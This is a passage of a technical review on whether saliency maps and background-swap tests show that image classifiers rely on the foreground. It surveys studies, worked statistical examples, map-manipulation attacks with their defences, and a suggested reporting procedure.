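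Bassi and colleagues argue that LRP is safe from spurious mapping because it follows the signal back to the input. The same argument should cover gradient times input. But a network can use the background in other ways that these methods miss. A network like the one in the earlier gating example would satisfy the ISNet penalty perfectly, because its map is blank over the background even though its output depends on it. The results with swapped shapes show that the ISNets didn't learn a solution of this kind, which their LRP maps could not have shown.

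### Do corrected maps go with better generalization?

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks that generalize well also have maps concentrated on the right anatomy. They had assumed so when they began the work.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on two X-ray tasks with a built-in shortcut. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the unhealthy patients in the training set came from a Spanish collection and 10% from the NIH. The second was to detect pneumonia, and in 90% of the positive images the X-ray beam passed through the patient in the same direction. The test sets reversed both relationships, so a network that relied on the shortcut would tend to give wrong answers.

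The study compared several ways of steering a network towards the mask:

- *Shuffled background* trains on images whose pixels outside the mask are in random order, and tests on whole images.
- *ActDiff* penalises the difference between the network's internal values for the original image and for a copy with a shuffled background.
- *GradMask* penalises background gradients of the difference between the two logits.
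- RRR works as described above.

The table gives the test AUC, followed by the overlap between the mask and an integrated gradients map. To measure overlap, Viviano and colleagues selected the map's top pixels, matching the number of pixels in the mask, then divided the area shared by the two regions by the area they cover together.

| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
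| Shuffled background | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.21 / 0.05 |

For the enlarged heart, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the overlap. For pneumonia, ActDiff had the best AUC and the worst overlap, while GradMask improved the overlap slightly but had an AUC no better than chance. When the heart data contained no shortcut, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48 and the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. Across all their networks, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC on the X-rays, but they did find one on artificial images, where the task was to count crosses and the shortcut was a small box in a corner.

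Maps can mislead with the X-rays, perhaps because the hospital or the direction of the beam can affect the whole picture, including the lungs, whereas the box in the artificial images is confined to a corner. Given what Dack and Dai found, a network could keep its attribution inside the mask and still use signs of which hospital took the X-ray. In a related explanation, Viviano and colleagues attribute the attribution outside the mask to filters that are learned inside it but may also respond to similar features elsewhere.

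The results are therefore strong evidence against using a clean map to predict how well a network will perform at a new hospital. They are weaker evidence about whether the network ignores the background, because the reversed test sets measure reliance on a shortcut wherever it appears in the image. Viviano and colleagues also caution that their samples were small and that the shifts between training and test data were unusually large.

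ActDiff directly penalises the effect of changing the background, without using a map. On pneumonia, it improved the AUC more than either method that penalised gradients did.

### Changing an image to change its map

In spurious mapping, nobody intended to deceive anyone. But people can also change maps on purpose, either through the image or through the network.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to photographs so that their maps resembled the map of a different photograph. In one example, the map for a picture of a dog was made to resemble the map for a picture of a cat. They tested six methods on VGG-16, including gradient times input, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs stayed almost the same. Results were comparable with three other architectures.

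A model with two pixels shows how this can happen. Let

f = max(F, B)

which a ReLU network can compute as F + ReLU(B − F). If F = 1 and B = 0.99, the logit is 1 and all of the attribution goes to the foreground. If F = 0.99 and B = 1, the logit is still 1, but all of the attribution goes to the background. A change of 0.01 in each pixel moves the foreground share from 100% to 0%.

The geometric reason is that all images with the same logit form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. In the example, the surface is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so a short step around the corner turns the gradient by 90 degrees. A large ReLU network has many such corners. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, in smoothed versions of such networks, the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's maximum curvature times the distance travelled along it.

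Their defence is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)), when computing the map, while leaving the network's predictions unchanged. A smaller β gives a rounder curve and a lower limit on how far the map can change. With β = 1, the foreground share in the example is about 50% for both images. SmoothGrad has a similar effect but requires a separate calculation for each noisy copy of the image. Both methods made manipulation substantially harder, even when the attacker targeted the smoothed map directly.

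Smoothing mainly protects a map against small changes to the image. If the original map was blank over a background that affected the classifier's output, the recovered map will be wrong too.

### Changing a network without changing its predictions

Changing the network is a more serious problem for claims about the background, because it can affect every map a reader sees. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) reports that Heo and colleagues (2019) trained networks whose maps highlighted different places, with only a very mild loss of accuracy. It then proves that, in principle, this can be done with no loss.

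Suppose that an image has two object pixels, F₁ and F₂, which have the same brightness in every real image. A classifier uses only the background:

f = B

Now add a term that is zero for every real image:

g = B + 100(F₁ − F₂)

Both classifiers give the same output for all real images, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them. When all three pixels are 1, the gradient times input map of f attributes everything to the background. The map of g attributes 100 to F₁, −100 to F₂ and 1 to B, so the foreground's share of the absolute attribution is 200/201, or 99.5%. The map of g is also complete, since its attributions add up to the logit of 1.

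Real images have many regularities of this kind. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and most random arrangements of pixels don't look like photographs. Suppose images have D pixel values but vary in only d independent directions, where d is much smaller than D. Training determines how the output changes in those d directions but not in the other D − d. The gradient covers all D directions, so most of it can take almost any value without affecting predictions on real images.

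Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs on the data and has a map close to the target. The theorem covers the input gradient, gradient times input and ε-LRP. It assumes that the data lie exactly on a surface with d dimensions, which is a common assumption about images but only an approximation. If both maps are scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, the average squared difference between them is at most d/D, where D is the number of pixels in a greyscale image. For images of 224 by 224 pixels that vary in 500 directions, the limit would be about 0.01. To build such a classifier, Anders and colleagues train a copy of the network to match both the original's outputs and the target map, and the match carries over to test images.

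Their motivating example is a bank that rejects loan applicants because of their gender but presents explanations that mention only their finances. Similarly, a hospital supplier could provide a classifier that relies on corner markers but present a map that highlights the lungs.

The proposed defence projects the map onto the directions in which real images vary, which removes the part of the map that the data don't determine. In the example, F₁ and F₂ can only change together, so the projection averages their derivatives of 100 and −100 to zero. Only the background remains, and the foreground share falls from 99.5% to 0%, which is correct for this classifier. Using the defence on photographs requires estimating those directions from data first. Anders and colleagues found that projected maps were significantly more robust. But the projection also discards information about replacements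 that don't look like real images, such as a background painted black.

Ordinary training doesn't determine the open directions either, so two networks with identical predictions may have quite different maps even if nobody manipulated them.

### Evidence from maps and from changed backgrounds

The ISNet and a manipulated network are trained in similar ways, using a loss with one term for the outputs and another for the maps. The ISNet's outputs have to match the correct labels, so it can stop using the background, whereas a manipulated network has to reproduce the original network's outputs, including any influence of the background. Both kinds of training can produce a clean map, so the map doesn't show which one a developer used.

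If a developer trains a network to produce clean maps, those maps are no longer independent evidence that the network ignores the background. They show that the training met its target. A different mapping method can sometimes check the result, as LRP did for GAIN, but not if it is closely related to the method used in training. For example, RRR makes background gradients small, which also makes gradient times input small there.

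Changing the background still provides independent evidence, because it measures the output itself. Swapping shapes showed that GAIN relied on the background despite its clean Grad-CAM maps. In the example with three pixels, painting the background black lowers the logit from 1 to 0 for both f and g, although one map puts 0% of the attribution on the object and the other puts 99.5% there. But the replacement backgrounds must be new to the network, because good results on ten backgrounds it was trained on may not carry over to an eleventh.

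## Which tests measure reliance on the background directly?

Direct tests of background reliance compare a classifier's outputs for the same foreground on two backgrounds, B and B′. They need masks and edited images but no gradients. The main choice is what to use as B′, and it determines which of the three claims a result is evidence about.

### Swapping whole backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) swapped the whole background, rather than small shapes in it as in the ISNet experiments. They built ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, with 450 test images per class. They cut out each object with a segmentation program and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from the object's own class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class, so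 it carries no information about the label. The *background gap* is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

The table compares a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet with one trained only on photographs from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
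| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two networks would score the same on an ordinary test, but the second has more than twice the background gap. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Finer classes and more training images each reduced the gap only slightly.

Without Mixed-Same, the background's effect would have looked much larger. The ImageNet-trained network lost 19.9 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, but it had already lost 13.9 of them on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds come from the right class. Those 13.9 points may come from rough edges, missing parts of objects, or reliance on details of the original scene. The background gap excludes them and counts only the 6.0 points due to class information in the background, so it is a cautious estimate of reliance.

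The gap is relevant to the accuracy claim. It ranged from 6 to 22 points across the ten networks in the study, and more accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps. These figures are for networks from 2020, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

The same objects gave much less support to the claim that changing the background leaves the prediction unchanged. For 87.5% of them, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 label 52% of non-insect objects as insects. These results are compatible with a modest average gap. If each background had an independent 5% chance of changing a prediction, a single random swap would usually change nothing, but there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 swaps changed the prediction.

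Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, ran background swaps on more recent networks, including several *transformers*, which divide an image into patches and pass information between any two of them. They tested on ImageNet-9, on their own recombined ImageNet photographs, and on CounterAnimal, which contrasts animals in common and uncommon surroundings. Training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds narrowed the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds for every transformer, mostly by raising accuracy on the unusual ones. It also raised the ratio of the object's share of the attribution to its share of the image area for almost all networks, in both Grad-CAM and integrated gradients maps.

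The recombined images may slightly understate reliance on the background. When the software had several possible outlines for an object, it favoured those that left a background which six trained classifiers did not assign to the object's class. This removes leftover parts of the object, but it can also remove background evidence that the test is supposed to measure.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests 100 animal photographs, placing each animal on two backgrounds, one from its own class and one from a random class. The numbers in this example are invented.

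The researcher first computes the *logit margin*, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. For one cow on grass, the cow logit is 6.0 and the camel logit is 4.5, so the margin is 1.5. For the same cow on sand, the logits are 5.6 and 6.1, so the margin is −0.5 and the network predicts "camel". The margin fell by 2.0 but the cow logit fell by only 0.4, so measuring only the cow logit would miss most of the effect.

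Over all 100 animals, the margin changes by −0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error is 2.0/√100 = 0.2, which gives a 95% interval of −0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or about −1.2 to −0.4.

For accuracy, the researcher counts how each animal fared on both backgrounds:

| | Right on the random-class background | Wrong on the random-class background |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the same-class background | 74 | 14 |
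| Wrong on the same-class background | 4 | 8 |

Accuracy falls from 88% to 78%. Because every animal appears twice, the uncertainty comes from the 18 animals whose result changed:

standard error = √(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)²/100) / 100 ≈ 4.1 percentage points

The 95% interval for the drop is therefore about 2 to 18 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would give a wider interval that includes zero.

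For these backgrounds, the accuracy claim fails by 2 to 18 points. The prediction claim fails for at least 18 animals, and may also fail for some of the 8 that the network got wrong both times, since its two wrong answers may differ. The independence claim fails if any logit changes.

Even if none of the 100 predictions had changed, the result would still need a confidence interval, because the true rate of change for animals and backgrounds of this kind could be as high as about 3%.

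### Adding noise to one region

Noise offers a way to compare the two regions without a second photograph. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, a dataset they call RIVAL10. They added random noise of the same strength to every pixel of the object, or to every pixel of the background, at seven strengths. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two, *relative foreground sensitivity* is

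RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. With 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise, the score is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is the largest difference possible for a given mean accuracy ā. Dividing by it allows a fair comparison between networks that differ in how well they resist noise.

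But a network can have a high RFS and still rely on the background. Suppose background noise lowers accuracy from 95% to 50%, and object noise lowers it to zero. The RFS is then 0.5/0.5 = 1, the best possible score, even though the network loses 45 points when only the background changes. The accuracy claim depends on that loss, not on how it compares with the loss from object noise.

Moayeri and colleagues found that networks were more sensitive to noise on the object on average, with large differences between types:

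- Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below ordinary ResNets.
- *Contrastive* training, in which a network learns to match related images or captions instead of predicting labels, also lowered RFS in both ResNets and transformers.
- Transformers sometimes scored below ResNets when the noise was weak. Their RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while that of ResNets stayed about the same.
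- For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object.

The low scores of adversarially trained ResNets cast doubt on judging networks by their maps, because Shah and colleagues got cleaner gradient maps with the same kind of training.

The study also compared Grad-CAM maps with its own measurements. The overlap between map and object was similar for most networks even though their RFS differed widely, and adversarially trained ResNets had high overlap despite having the lowest RFS. The maps reflected differences between classes better. Sorting the photographs by how little attribution fell on the object revealed water behind ships and branches behind birds, the two classes with low foreground sensitivity. The maps therefore helped somewhat in finding suspicious backgrounds, but not in deciding which network relied on backgrounds more.

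Equal noise per pixel disturbs a large region more in total than a small one, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with equal total noise and got nearly the same results. However, noise leaves much of the scene recognisable, especially at low strength, so a network can still detect and use the grass in a background. Stable accuracy under noise is therefore only weak evidence that accuracy would hold if the background were replaced with a different scene.

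In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied a noise test to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images in words. They first trained the model with a reward for placing attribution inside a box around the part of the image relevant to the question. The average share of attribution inside the box rose from 19% to 30%. They then added noise to the relevant region or to the rest of the image, and report that background noise reduced the trained model's accuracy less than the original model's.

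Their figures don't seem to bear this out. Read so that stronger noise does more harm, they give the following losses in percentage points:

| | Noise on the relevant region (weak / strong) | Noise on the background (weak / strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0 / 20.3 | 6.9 / 15.4 |
| Trained model | 16.4 / 25.5 | 8.0 / 15.4 |

The trained model was more accurate under background noise, but only because its accuracy without noise was higher (74.4% instead of 70.8%). The noise reduced its accuracy by at least as much. The model did become more sensitive to the relevant region, and this alone would raise its RFS from about 0.04 to 0.11 at the weaker noise. So rewarding better-placed attribution can improve both the map and a relative measure without making the model less dependent on the background.

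### Removing the background or the object

Painting the background one colour is easier than swapping it. When Moayeri and colleagues made the background grey, adversarially trained ResNets lost the most accuracy, along with SimCLR, a contrastively trained ResNet. Transformers did well. The researchers then trained a new final layer for each network on grey-background images. Only the transformers regained high accuracy, so the final layer never having received such images doesn't fully explain the other networks' losses.

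Replacing the background with grey tests the claims about prediction and accuracy for a grey background, which few users will encounter. Blurring the background looks more natural but is a weaker test, because it keeps the colours and the rough layout. A network that recognises a meadow by its green colour could still do so after blurring.

Removing the object instead shows how well a network can classify images from the background alone. On ImageNet-9, networks trained on the nine classes were right on 42% to 46% of images in which background texture covered the object, against 11% for guessing. Networks trained on all of ImageNet were right on only 12% to 21%. A score well above chance counts against the independence claim. Like Maguolo and Nanni's result with X-ray borders, it provides little evidence about the other two claims, because the object is missing.

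Xiao and colleagues tried to determine, for each image, whether a network needs the background. They counted the photographs that a network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly once the object was placed on a random background, and concluded that it needed the background for about 35% of the test set. That figure is probably too high, because the count compares edited images with unedited ones and so includes failures caused by cutting and pasting. The comparison with Mixed-Same would have excluded those failures.

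### Test sets that break the usual link

Another kind of test set contains combinations that were rare in training, such as a waterbird on land. The usual summary is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of object and background the network handles worst. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give figures from November 2026 for two such sets, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a transformer, both with ordinary training:

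| Test set | All images | Usual combinations | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 96.8% | 98.1% | 75.8% |
| UrbanCars | 94.7% | 98.3% | 47.7% |

The average accuracy reflects almost none of the problem. In UrbanCars, a network can use either the scenery or a second object, which usually appears near the car, as a shortcut to the label. Both count as background if the mask outlines only the car. The training sets contain these shortcuts by design, so the figures show what standard networks learn when a shortcut is available, not how much a network trained on other photographs relies on its backgrounds.

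Worst-group accuracy is imperfect evidence about the accuracy claim, because the groups may contain different birds as well as different backgrounds. Wang and Lu therefore also made matched pairs in which only the background changes. They measured the drop in the predicted class's logit to test the stricter version of the prediction claim. The logit margin would be a better measure, because it also takes into account the logit of the strongest rival class.

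They used the pairs to trace the background's influence through the network. At each layer, they replaced the internal values at the background's position with values from the image without that background. In early layers, this undid most of the effect on the prediction. In 91% of the Waterbirds pairs for the ResNet-50 and 93% for the transformer, the replacement stopped doing so past a certain depth, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then the influence had spread to other positions.

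This matters for maps made from late layers, such as Grad-CAM. Bassi and colleagues thought that ordinary training rarely moves background information to the object's position. Wang and Lu's result suggests that it often does, at least for pairs in which the background has a clear effect, the only ones they analysed. A late-layer map could then attribute the water's influence to the bird.

### Is the network reacting to the background or to the editing?

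Few training photographs contain pasted objects, grey surroundings or heavy noise, so a network may change its answer because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost a useful background. This effect can be very large, as Hooker and colleagues found when they erased random pixels.

How much this objection matters depends on the claim. The independence claim covers every background, including bizarre ones, so any change in the logits refutes it. But testing a classifier on grey backgrounds is little help in predicting how it will handle cows on beaches. The objection is serious for the accuracy claim and most uses of the prediction claim, and researchers have answered it in several ways.

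One solution is to edit the control image in the same way. Mixed-Same does this for whole backgrounds. DeGrave and colleagues did it for X-ray markers by also swapping random patches of the same size. A matched patch works well for a small marker, but when the background fills most of the frame, there is no other region of similar size to swap. The sensible control is then another background pasted with the same tool.

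CounterAnimal and tests at new hospitals use unedited images, but the objects or patients change along with the background.

A third approach fills the removed area with something plausible. The ROAD test replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This suits scattered pixels but can't produce a new landscape. Image-generating software can, but it introduces its own biases. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because it may well fill a gap on a flower with an insect. Nauen and colleagues did use such software, to erase the original object from each replacement background. When they trained networks on images of objects pasted onto replacement backgrounds, erasing the original objects raised ImageNet accuracy from 43.0% to 68.7%.

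Tests of the maps themselves have the same problem, because their results depend just as much on what replaces the removed parts of an image. Muzellec and colleagues combined two such tests in their score: *deletion*, which removes the highest-ranked parts first, and *insertion*, which adds them first to an empty image. These tests measure faithfulness rather than reliance on the background.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) measured this dependence with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four ways of removing patches. The table gives the average confidence over the whole deletion (lower is better) for a random order and the two best methods.

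| How patches were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Left out of the calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When patches were replaced with black, a value far below anything in the scans, the best maps were hardly distinguishable from a random order. The scores in the first row are all close to 0.333, the average over three classes for a network that gives the same output for every image. A few black patches apparently disrupted the network so badly that their location no longer mattered. In the last row, patches were dropped from the computation entirely, which transformers allow, and the maps clearly beat the random order.

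Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods also changed, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the confidence intervals of the two best methods overlap in every row. The choice of class had a larger effect. When they averaged Grad-CAM maps over all three classes instead of using one class's map, the score in the last row worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. They say the scores can also depend on the size of the removed pieces and on whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one, but they did not test either choice. Their classifier was right on only 57% of scans, and they did not include gradient times input.

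The first row shows why extreme fill values are a problem for background tests. If black fill disrupts the output wherever it is applied, a large drop after blacking out the background doesn't show that the network was using the background's content. Blacking out an equally large region elsewhere, or using several milder fills, would reveal this problem.

### Untried backgrounds and cues that cross the outline

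Each of these tests covers only some backgrounds. A random sample supports a statement about average accuracy on similar backgrounds, but it can easily miss a rare background that changes many predictions, like the one that made the classifier label half of all objects as insects. Searching for harmful backgrounds helps find these cases, but only within the researcher's collection, which won't include backgrounds from scanners that no hospital has bought yet.

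A subtler limitation is that some cues don't belong to the foreground or the background. If a researcher blacks out a bird along its outline, the remaining "background" contains a black bird shape. Covering the bird with a rectangle hides its shape but still reveals its size. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of such cues with a network trained only on objects against black, so it couldn't have learned to use backgrounds. It classified about 23% of the images correctly with the object covered, roughly twice the rate of guessing.

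Position is another such cue. Nauen and colleagues pasted objects into each cell of a three-by-three grid and found that ten networks trained in the ordinary way were 18% to 24% less accurate, in relative terms, when the object was away from the centre. A background swap that leaves the object in place can't detect this reliance on position.

Swapping the background can leave information about the original scene in the foreground. A sunset colours the cow as well as the field, and the lungs in an X-ray carry signs of the hospital. A network that uses these traces can appear not to rely on the background. Shadows cause the opposite problem. The cow's shadow on the grass lies outside the usual mask, so a network that uses it to work out the cow's shape will appear to rely on the background.

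## How should a map be reported when claiming that a classifier attends to the foreground?

Changing the background directly tests whether a classifier ignores it, but many papers use only maps to support the claim that a classifier attends to the object. The conclusions a reader can draw from those maps depend on how the researchers chose the images, what they measured and what they compared the result with.

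### From chosen pictures to measured shares

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of research on explainable AI, found that one in three papers evaluated their explanations only with individual examples. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies. Of the 193 that validated their explanations in some way, 104 relied on experts or users and only 10 on quantitative metrics alone. Experts can judge whether a map looks plausible, but they can't see from it whether the network used the highlighted region. Quantitative tests have often had discouraging results. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Li and Kalpathy-Cramer, 2020) tested eight methods, and every one failed at least one of the paper's criteria.

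*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) claims direct evidence that a small network trained to recognise 38 hand signs suppresses the background. The evidence is eight Grad-CAM maps, made for one image from each of the network's four best and four worst classes. Every map peaked on the signing hand, even when the hand was in front of brightly coloured lockers or a whiteboard covered in writing. But even if the eight images were a random sample, the peak could still miss the hand in as many as 31% of images, at 95% confidence. The position of a peak also can't show what the network would do if the lockers were a different colour.

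Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, collected 7,934 unedited photographs that mislead object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and name it. For 1,000 random images, they computed integrated gradients for the class of the highest-scoring box and measured the share of the attribution that lay inside that box. The share was more than half for most classes, and they concluded that the detector makes little use of an object's surroundings.

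That share is not corrected for area. If a box covers 60% of the image, a uniform map puts 60% of its attribution inside the box. The box also includes any background in its corners. Lau and colleagues had better evidence from a second experiment. They placed objects on six new backgrounds, such as a beach and a forest, and the class probabilities changed little on average. However, they used a different detector from the one they had mapped, so this experiment can't confirm what the maps suggested about the mapped one.

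Nauen and colleagues corrected for area with a score they call *foreground focus*:

foreground focus = (attribution on the object ÷ attribution in the whole image) ÷ (area of the object ÷ area of the image)

A uniform map scores 1. Nauen and colleagues compared networks on the same test images, so differences in the photographs can't explain why the score rose after training on recombined images. The score still describes only the maps. One type of transformer scored below 1 with Grad-CAM, and they suspect its implementation rather than its use of the background. They tested reliance on the background separately, by swapping backgrounds.

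A few small objects can dominate the average foreground focus across images, because the highest possible score is 20 for an object that fills 5% of the image but only 1.25 for one that fills 80%.

### A reporting procedure

The steps below apply to gradient times input. The first three are decisions to make before looking at any test maps.

1. State whether the prediction, accuracy or independence claim is meant, and which replacement backgrounds it covers.
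2. Fix the logit, the pixel encoding, the rule for combining colour channels and the scaling. Each can change the foreground share or the look of the map, so someone who tries several combinations could report the most flattering one. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, already ask researchers to state hypotheses in advance and to describe preprocessing such as normalization.
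3. Use every test image or a random sample, including images that the classifier gets wrong. Choose any printed examples by a fixed rule.
4. Divide the foreground share by the object's share of the area, and report small and large objects separately. It also helps to separate the object's interior from its boundary, as *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) does for pieces of broken frescoes, because attribution along an outline may come from the edge in the photograph.
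5. Calculate the same ratio for an edge detector and for several untrained copies of the network. If they score as high as the trained network, the score doesn't depend on what the network learned.
6. Repeat the calculation with pixel values stored on another scale, adjusting the first layer's biases so that the outputs stay the same. If the share changes, it depends on which brightness the software stores as zero. Then map the difference between the winning logit and each leading rival, which can reveal a background that affects only another class.
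7. Report the bias remainder, which the foreground share leaves out.
8. Train a copy of the network with a known background cue. Confirm that adding the cue changes the copy's predictions, then compare its maps with the original network's maps of the same marked images. If the maps look alike, a clean map is no evidence against a cue of that kind. The planted cue should resemble the suspected one, since a method that reveals a hospital tag may miss a blurred background.
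9. Change the background as stated in step 1, and report the effect on logits, predictions or accuracy with a confidence interval.

A researcher with time for only one measurement should make the last one. The other steps show how much, if anything, the map adds to that measurement.

Step 5 takes little effort and can show that a map does no better than a simple control. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, computed attribution maps for a network that detects AI-generated photographs, using 200 real photographs in which software had altered one region. The altered region received 17% of the attribution in a random map, 21% with integrated gradients, and 25% with an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The comparison slightly disadvantages integrated gradients, because the network flagged only 75 of the 200 photographs and may not have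 used the altered region in the rest. Kuturin and colleagues accept a map only if the confidence interval for its advantage over the best control that doesn't use the network is entirely above zero.

Maps from untrained networks can also locate the foreground. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up the activations in a late layer of ResNet-50 and drew a box around the strongest region. The box matched the labelled object in 51.9% of ImageNet photographs with trained weights and in 48.2% with random weights. They suspect that this is because smooth backgrounds switch off more of the network's units than textured objects do. The gap was much wider with a method that also depends on the final layer's weights, at 52.9% against 33.8%. These figures come from activation maps, so a study that uses gradient times input has to compute its own control.

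### A worked example

Suppose that objects fill 30% of each image and receive 60% of the absolute attribution. The researcher runs both controls and gets the following results (all numbers in this example are invented):

| Map | Share on the object | Ratio to area |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30% | 1.0 |
| Edge detector | 54% | 1.8 |
| Untrained network | 57% | 1.9 |
| Trained network | 60% | 2.0 |

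The trained network's share is 30 points above that of a uniform map, but the untrained network's share is already 27 points above. A ratio of 2.0 reported by itself might therefore look more impressive than it is.

The last 3 points may be due to chance. Suppose the difference between the two networks' ratios averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across images. With 200 images, the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.22, so the researcher can't claim that training changed the ratio. With 1,000 images, it runs from 0.04 to 0.16, so the researcher can write that training slightly increased the concentration of attribution on objects.

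Neither result supports a claim about the background. Two classifiers could produce this same table even if new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of one by 1 point and the other by 15. The small advantage over the untrained network isn't evidence that the classifier relies on the background, because this measurement doesn't show whether it does.

If the trained network's ratio were 3.0 and the controls stayed the same, the researcher could say that training had moved attribution strongly towards the object. The researcher could then use the planted cue in step 8 to test whether these maps can reveal a background that the classifier relies on.

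### Controls in a mammography audit

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) applied such controls in an audit of breast X-rays. It tested whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. The audit covered 1,345 X-ray views with cancer and three types of network trained to tell malignant from benign lesions. It classified and mapped each view with a network that had not been trained on that patient's images. The maps came from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, but not gradient times input.

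Jaheen corrected for area with a score called *energy lift*:

energy lift = log₂ (attribution per pixel in the lesion ÷ attribution per pixel in the rest of the breast)

A uniform map scores 0 bits, and each additional bit means the ratio doubles. Mixing in 1% of a uniform map keeps the score finite when the lesion receives no attribution. In the worked example, the object has 60% of the attribution on 30% of the area, so its attribution would be 3.5 times as dense as the rest, or about 1.8 bits. The highest possible lift still rises as lesions get smaller, so Jaheen also adjusted for lesion size.

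The image-only control subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the X-ray from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that are brighter than their surroundings. The table gives the average lift in dense breasts minus the average in other breasts, in bits. The adjusted figures account for differences between cases, such as lesion type and size.

| Map | Unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
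| Image only | −0.44 | Not given |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

All three methods did worse in dense breasts, but so did the image-only map, because lesions stand out less there. After correction for the number of tests, only occlusion's gap was significantly larger than the image-only gap. Much of the rest came from dense breasts more often having clusters of calcium specks, which scored 1.81 bits lower than solid lumps. Occlusion's adjusted gap was significant, but it came mostly from one of the three architectures and was no longer significant when Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods.

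Unlike the image-only map, Grad-CAM maps from randomized networks showed no gap. Neither did integrated gradients maps from a randomized ResNet-50, the only network on which Jaheen ran that check. The gaps in the trained networks' maps therefore depended on the trained weights, though the visibility of the lesions probably contributed. Either control alone would have left out part of this explanation.

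The audit also tested the classifiers without using maps. Jaheen filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue, recorded how far the malignancy logit fell, and subtracted the average fall from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The subtraction removes the general effect of editing. By this measure, the networks' reliance on lesions was 0.34 lower on the logit scale in dense breasts (95% interval 0.16 to 0.52). Some of the maps that seemed worse may therefore have accurately reflected this lower reliance.

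This test changes the foreground, so it can't show that a classifier ignores the background. A network may use both the lesion and the tissue around it. To support a claim about the background, a researcher would have to keep the lesion and replace the surrounding tissue. Jaheen also used a single collection of digitized films. The adjusted gaps for Grad-CAM varied as much between training runs as between architectures, so a result from one trained network may not hold for another.

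### Sharper maps can be less faithful

None of the area-corrected scores measures faithfulness, and the best-looking map may be the wrong one to report. Ahmed and Syfullah compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that produced tighter maps of the fingers, using deletion and insertion tests on 200 images, with blur to remove pixels. The table gives the average probability of the predicted class, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

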